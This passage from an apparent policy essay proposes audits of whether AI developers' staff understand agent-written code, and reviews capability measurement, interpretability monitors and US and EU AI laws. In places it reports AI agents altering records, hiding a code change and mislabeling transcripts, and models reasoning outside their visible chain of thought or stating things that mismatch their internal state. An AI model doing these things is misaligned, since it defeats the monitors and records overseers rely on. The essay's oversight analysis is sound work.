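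Trying to load a web page from inside the exercise would have revealed the open connection in a minute, without an oral examination, and would have been better evidence than anyone's explanation. But somebody has to think of running that check, and a person who understands how the exercise connects to other systems is more likely to do so. An audit of Anthropic's own staff might still have missed the problem, because an outside partner had built the exercises.

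### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Safety frameworks depend on tests of both what models can do and how they behave, and the capability tests are becoming harder to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizons of public models are doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

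METR needed harder tasks because models had nearly outgrown the old ones. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explained that METR had few very long tasks, and that for many of those it had estimated how long a person would take instead of timing anyone.

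*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10% however it was calculated. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that models were improving quickly without knowing whether a particular model had crossed a limit of, say, 24 hours.

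Judgment is harder to test than endurance. Software can check whether a program runs, but not whether a research direction is worth pursuing. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They could judge this only because they know what a useful evaluation looks like. On tasks like this, the graders' understanding limits how good a behavioral test can be.

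Outsiders may not see the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up research at the company, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. A government agency with a legal right to see the evidence could get around the redactions, but it would still face METR's other difficulty, that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

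### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could provide evidence that depends less on what a model says or does in a test. Lindsey gives this as one reason his team changed its priorities. As models improve, more of their reasoning may happen without appearing in the chain of thought, and monitors that read only what a model writes would then miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

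The alternative is to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but Lindsey's team has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

They also help investigators work out why a model acted as it did in an incident. In the PyPI case, Anthropic's analysis of activations "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state or conveyed more confidence than that state did. A regulator could not reasonably stop a project on evidence this weak, but it might be a good reason to look further.

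If interpretability tools improve, examiners could fairly expect more of staff, such as knowing why a model they trained had begun to flatter its users. For now, interpretability is a useful supplement to behavioral evidence but adds very little to what an engineer can explain.

### Which harms leave a role for process evidence?

Coglianese and Lazer's framework turns on whether officials can measure the result they care about. For AI the answer varies with the harm.

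| Type of harm | How well behavioral evidence captures it | What comprehension could add |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and easy to recognize, such as lying to users about completed work | Well | Little, if the tests are sound |
| Dependent on how people use a released model | Poorly before release, better afterwards | Little |
| Very rare but severe, such as an agent attacking outside systems | Poorly in tests, somewhat better through monitoring | Knowledge of what the monitors and barriers would miss |
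| Different in tests and in real use | Poorly | Knowledge of how the tests differ from real use, but not of the model's likely behavior |
| Faults that distort the evidence itself | Very poorly, since the results may look better | The most, because someone who knows how a result came about may see that it is wrong |

Process evidence cannot fill every gap that tests leave, because some harms depend on how people use a model. Coglianese and Crum compare a general-purpose model to a kitchen knife, which can dice a tomato or injure someone. Neither studying the knife more closely nor questioning its maker would reveal which will happen. For these harms, the most useful evidence comes from watching what happens after release.

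Tests and incident records can miss faults that distort the evidence itself. If test questions leak into the training data, the model's safety score rises. AI agents can also distort the evidence, and Anthropic has collected case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. A regulator who relied on those records would see an improvement or notice nothing. A person who knows where the records come from has some chance of noticing the fault, and it is hard to see what else would prompt anyone to look.

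The case for process evidence is therefore strongest for the people who run the tests, monitors and barriers around a model. It is weaker for others who merge code, since tests and ordinary review will find many of the faults in, for example, a login page. This is an inference from how the evidence can go wrong. Nobody has shown that developers whose staff understand their monitors better have fewer incidents, and the same is true of comprehension in general.

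Developers can also test monitors directly, which reduces the need to rely on anyone's understanding of them. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its incidents. The software that blocks dangerous actions in its coding agent's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But these tests used behavior Anthropic already knew about. For behavior nobody has seen yet, one of the few checks available in advance is to ask a monitor's builders what could get past it.

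## How could a comprehension requirement be written and enforced?

Legislators who wanted developers to put such questions to their staff could build on existing laws and standards. Several already require AI companies to manage the risks of their models, and modest changes could add a comprehension requirement to some of them.

### What AI rules already require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," the legal version of a safety framework, which covers ten topics. These include how the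 company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally, but not what its staff understand.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has almost the same list. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), but it too requires only plans and compliance with them.

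Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law as the first in any state to do so. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the audits and the duty to write a framework begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and must have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The act sets no competence requirement for the developer's engineers.

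The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding, but by the people who oversee a finished system, not the engineers who trained it. Article 9 requires continuous risk management for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Coglianese and Crum count this as management-based regulation. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them, such as recruiters, can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not specify well how much those people must understand. Neither article applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products.

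In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It asks developers of the most advanced models to write and follow a safety framework and to assign responsibility for managing risk, so it too is mainly about plans. OpenAI and Anthropic are both certified for their model development under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues say that the standard's auditors check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the work.

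The state laws already offer one way to enforce a comprehension requirement. Bodkin and colleagues recommend that developers write the details of their audits into their safety frameworks. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise to stop work after a failed audit would have legal force. But neither state requires that promise, and the risk of a penalty discourages developers from making it. The penalty is also capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that stood to lose $20 million by suspending a project, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would save money by paying the penalty.

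New York might be able to require developers to report the results of comprehension checks without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state financial regulator's power to write rules under the act as broad. The act lets the regulator consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule that stopped releases would probably need new legislation.

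### Choosing what to write into the rule

The first choice Coglianese and Lazer identify in drafting a management-based rule is whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. For comprehension, planning means deciding which work people must understand and how to check that they do. Carrying out the plan means making the checks and acting when someone fails. A developer has little reason to do either if it expects a failed check to delay a release, so the rule has to require both.

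Drafters also have to decide how much to spell out. The Massachusetts rules on toxic chemicals call for a "good faith and reasonable effort" by firms to find ways to use less. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents is much more detailed and lists eight kinds of operating instructions that a plant must write, from initial startup to equipment inspections.

A vague comprehension rule might require developers to ensure that their staff adequately understand AI-assisted work. Inspectors could easily disagree about what this means, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector who has grown too close to a firm can exploit such ambiguity in the firm's favor. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected to similar vagueness in the original RAISE Act, which she said would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity."

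A very specific rule, by contrast, is easy to evade. If two engineers had to explain every change of more than 500 lines, agents would soon submit changes just under the limit. US bank regulators have avoided the difficulty for now by excluding generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance on managing the risks of financial models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving."

A sensible compromise would set the requirements that don't depend on how a company builds its models. The rule could say that a named person must answer questions without AI help before certain decisions, that the company must keep the answers, and that wrong answers must trigger some action. The company could decide which changes are risky and what to ask about them. The regulator could publish examples as nonbinding guidance, as the FDA does for juice, and update them when the tools change. A juice company that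 departs from the FDA's guidance has to show scientifically that its own method works. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms may come to treat guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility the law gave them.

Another choice is whether the regulator should approve each plan before the company uses it. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States reviews them when an inspector visits. Coglianese and Lazer think the FDA's limited budget explains the difference. They see more value in early involvement when nobody is sure what a good plan looks like, when firms have reason to hide what they find, and when the regulator has expertise to share. The first two conditions clearly apply to AI developers, who are few enough that an agency could read every plan.

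A developer may change its methods several times a year, and it shouldn't have to wait months for permission to improve its checks. The regulator could approve the list of systems that the checks cover and the standard for passing, since a developer would be most tempted to weaken these. The developer could file its plan for everything else and change it freely.

### A plan for a training pipeline

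The planning system that juice companies use can show what a plan for human comprehension of AI might contain. A training pipeline is the series of programs that collects and filters data, trains a model on it and tests the result. In this example, the hazard is a change to the pipeline that nobody responsible can explain. The example's company and figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Apple juice | Training pipeline |
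|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Germs on the apples | A change that nobody responsible can explain |
| Control point | The pasteurizer | Approval of the pipeline before each large training run |
| Limit | Six seconds at 160°F | For each high-risk change, someone responsible can say correctly, without AI help, what it does, what happens with bad input and how a failure would show up |
| Monitoring | An operator checks the temperature every hour | An examiner from another team questions the people responsible for each high-risk change and for a sample of the rest |
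| Corrective action | Hold the juice made since the temperature fell, and fix the cause | Keep the change out of the run, check the team's other recent changes, and find out why nobody understood it |
| Verification | Compare the recorder with an accurate thermometer | Have outsiders repeat some of the checks, and compare the results with defects |
| Records | A signed log of actual temperatures | The questions, answers, grade, examiner, version of the code and action taken |

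The control point comes late in the process, as it does for a juice company, which kills germs at the pasteurizer rather than in the orchard. Agents introduce the hazard when they write the code, but the AI company can still remove it easily until the training run begins. After that, removing a flaw may mean training the model again.

Suppose staff and agents have completed 40 pieces of work on the pipeline since the last run. The company counts 12 as high-risk because they affect the data filters, the code that scores the model's answers during training, or the safety tests. It checks all 12, plus seven of the other 28 chosen at random in case it has misjudged which work is risky. If each check takes four hours from an examiner and one hour from each of two engineers, the 19 checks take 114 hours. That is almost three weeks of work for one person, which costs little compared with a large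 training run.

One of the twelve is the script that filters test questions out of the training data. The engineer tells the examiner that the script skips damaged files, but the code lets them through unchecked. The company returns to the previous version of the script for this run and rechecks the data that the new version has already filtered. It also checks the four other changes the team has made since the team last passed, much as the juice company holds everything processed after the last good reading. The engineers then study the script, repair it and answer new questions. The company asks how the mistake happened, learns that the engineers had relied on an agent's summary of the code, and stops accepting such summaries as proof of review.

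If the run cannot start without the new script, the company may have to leave expensive computers idle while the team studies it. The company could avoid most of this idle time by checking such changes as they are finished and using the approval meeting to confirm that nobody has altered them since.

The limit is the weakest part of the plan. The juice limit rests on laboratory measurements of how many microbes survive at each temperature, but nobody has measured how many defects remain after a set of correct answers. The company therefore has to treat its limit as a guess and rely on verification to improve it.

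It would also be hard to verify that the checks predict defects, because if the plan works, changes that fail never reach a training run. Every defect found later would come from a change that passed, so the checks would look useless or even harmful. To avoid this, the company could have a reviewer who does not know the grades search each failed change for defects before anyone repairs it, along with a passed change of similar size. With one training run a month, the company would make 228 checks a year. By the earlier estimate of about 420 audits, it would need almost two years to learn whether teams that passed had fewer defects, and longer if it searched only some of the passed changes.

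Comprehension records matter most after something goes wrong, and a flaw may not show up until long after training. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use, plus five years, and the same period would suit comprehension records.

### Who asks the questions, and who pays them

Because the company examines itself under this plan, the government would need someone to check that the company's examiners ask hard questions. Coglianese and Lazer say that how often an inspector must be present depends on what the inspector is looking for. An occasional visit is enough to see whether a plant has installed a refrigerator, but checking that it cleans requires an almost continuous presence, because some firms will clean only when an inspector is there. Understanding is more like cleaning, since a team can lose its understanding within weeks if it stops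 reading what its agents write.

Bodkin and colleagues would place outside auditors inside a company for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, but both cover access, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to obtain.

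The most obvious objection is that the developer would be paying its own examiners. The Illinois law addresses part of this problem by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring payment that depends on what the auditor finds. But the developer still picks the auditor each year, and an auditor who wants to be picked again has a reason to be lenient. A research group may also be under pressure if it depends on a company for access to its models.

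Bodkin and colleagues argue that the strongest protection is a mandatory audit by someone the developer did not choose. They also propose that auditors rotate between teams, and that a review board (the regulator itself, if the audits are mandatory) watch for auditors who skip difficult areas or let their standards drift. This seems right, but it requires a government to act, because a developer could end a voluntary arrangement. Funding would be easy to arrange, since Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. A state could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

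The number of qualified auditors needed is manageable. At the pace planned for Bodkin and colleagues' pilot, two full-time auditors would complete 88 audits a year, so five developers would need ten auditors, plus supervisors and replacements. If 5% of a developer's contributions would fail, 88 random audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Keeping auditors independent is harder, because developers would like to hire them. Bodkin and colleagues would bar auditors from examining work to which they had contributed, but a rule should also make auditors wait a year or more before joining a company they have audited. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the market for such auditors is new and small, and that its independence is in doubt because it depends on developers' cooperation.

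Coaching is a bigger problem for some checks than for others. An audit is supposed to show what people understood when they approved a piece of work, so a team that crams beforehand spoils the result. Preparing the audit in secret and giving short notice are good defenses when a team might face one once a year.

They would not work for the training pipeline, because everyone would know that the checks come before each run. But cramming is much less harmful there. If an engineer stays up late to learn what the filter does with damaged files and notices that it does the wrong thing, the check has worked. The main danger is a memorized explanation, which a good examiner can often expose by asking what would happen if part of the code changed.

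### A signal, a published figure or a gate

A regulator could use the results privately to decide where to look more closely. Bodkin and colleagues would use attention proxies this way, and their pilot would work similarly because it would not require the developer to stop anything. In the earlier invented example, targeting inspections with the results nearly doubled the number of defective changes that inspectors found. Engineers lose little by failing, so they have less reason to rehearse. But if the developer ignores a bad result and the regulator is too busy to follow up, the flawed change still goes into the model.

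Publishing the results would put some pressure on developers, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend regular public reports with confidential details removed. But a yearly pass rate would be easy to misread. If a developer failed two of 22 random audits, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. A rival that failed five would look much worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If developers ran their own checks, the one with the hardest questions would publish the worst figures, and a company could appear to improve by making its questions easier.

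It would be more useful to publish how many checks a developer made, which systems they covered, how many failures it found and how long it took to resolve them. A developer that reported no failures in a year would then raise questions, as the meat inspectors who documented no violations should have.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that a failed audit should stop the work and any release that depends on it, including releases for use inside the company. Internal releases matter because companies use their strongest models internally before the public sees them. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the company would have to withdraw the unit's authority to release anything, undo the affected releases and add other safeguards. If a team did not hold its audit meeting on time, its work would stop until it did, so being too busy would not let a team avoid the audit.

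A team that disagrees with its grade can appeal to the review board, which relies mainly on the original meeting so that the team does not gain extra time to study. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal, so teams have no reason to appeal just to delay them. But a mistaken grade can hold up a release until the board decides, so a rule would need to set a short deadline for the board.

The main argument against a gate is that it also stops sound work. In the earlier example, teams fail on 220 of every 1,000 changes, and only 40 of those are defective, so the gate holds 180 sound changes along with the 40 defective ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a defect would do.

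Suppose each of the 220 holds costs $50,000 in delay, or $11 million in total. If a flaw in a training run costs $5 million to fix, the 40 defective changes would cost $200 million. The teams would not notice every flaw while relearning their work, but finding even one in ten would save $20 million, more than the holds cost. On an internal website, where a flaw might cost $20,000, the same holds would save at most $800,000.

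The case for a gate is weaker if serious defects are rare. If only 1% of changes had one, the gate would hold about 200 changes, at a cost of $10 million, to stop four flaws that would together cost $20 million. The company would break even only if the teams found half of them. A gate therefore makes most sense for a short list of systems where mistakes are expensive and hard to see, such as the training pipeline and the software that monitors models. For other work, a private signal would provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

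Developers may also weaken a gate they impose on themselves, because rivals will not wait for them to retrain their staff. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a company's leaders have their own reasons to want to know when staff have lost track of the work, and that a legal mandate covering every competitor would be the strongest remedy. The first reply is not very reassuring, given how developers have treated their voluntary safety commitments. The second is much better, since a hold puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when competitors face the same rule.

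Direct cost is not a strong objection to the audits, because a company that can afford to train an advanced model can afford the auditors' fees and the staff time. Apart from training the auditors and giving them access, the developer's main contribution to Bodkin and colleagues' pilot would be 22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people each.

### Who takes the blame

If a comprehension requirement acts as a gate, it matters how a company treats the people who fail. Bodkin and colleagues take up a concern that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 with the phrase "moral crumple zone." A person can end up absorbing the blame for a system they could not understand or control, as part of a car absorbs a crash. An engineer whose manager expects eight times as much code as in 2024 could easily end up in this position, because the engineer has to explain the result of a pace the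 manager set.

Under the proposal, a team answers as a group, failing should not affect anyone's performance review, and the company may not retaliate. An executive, not the engineer, is responsible for correcting a failure. Auditors should also allow for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language, and check that they have understood an answer by repeating it back.

These protections are well designed, but a company could evade the most important one. Its managers would receive the audit report and know who had attended. If a release was delayed because one engineer could not explain a script, they would remember it when choosing whom to promote, whatever the policy said. A regulator may have no power to prevent this, as OSHA said of workers who failed safety tests. The Illinois law protects employees who work on safety risks when they report dangers or violations, but failing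 an examination is not a report. A comprehension law would need its own protection for people who admit they do not understand something. Otherwise they will learn to bluff, and the checks will find fewer of the gaps in their understanding.

Protecting people too much could also make audits less effective. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less blindly on automation. They hope audits will have the same effect on engineers, but the effect may be weak if failing an audit has no consequences for anyone on the team.

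The best way to reconcile the two is probably to make the consequences fall on the work and on the people who decide how fast it moves. An engineer who could not explain a script would have to spend some time learning it, and the script would be held back until then. The executive responsible would have to account for the delay. If the same unit kept failing, the regulator could ask how much code each person was expected to approve and whether anyone had asked for more time.
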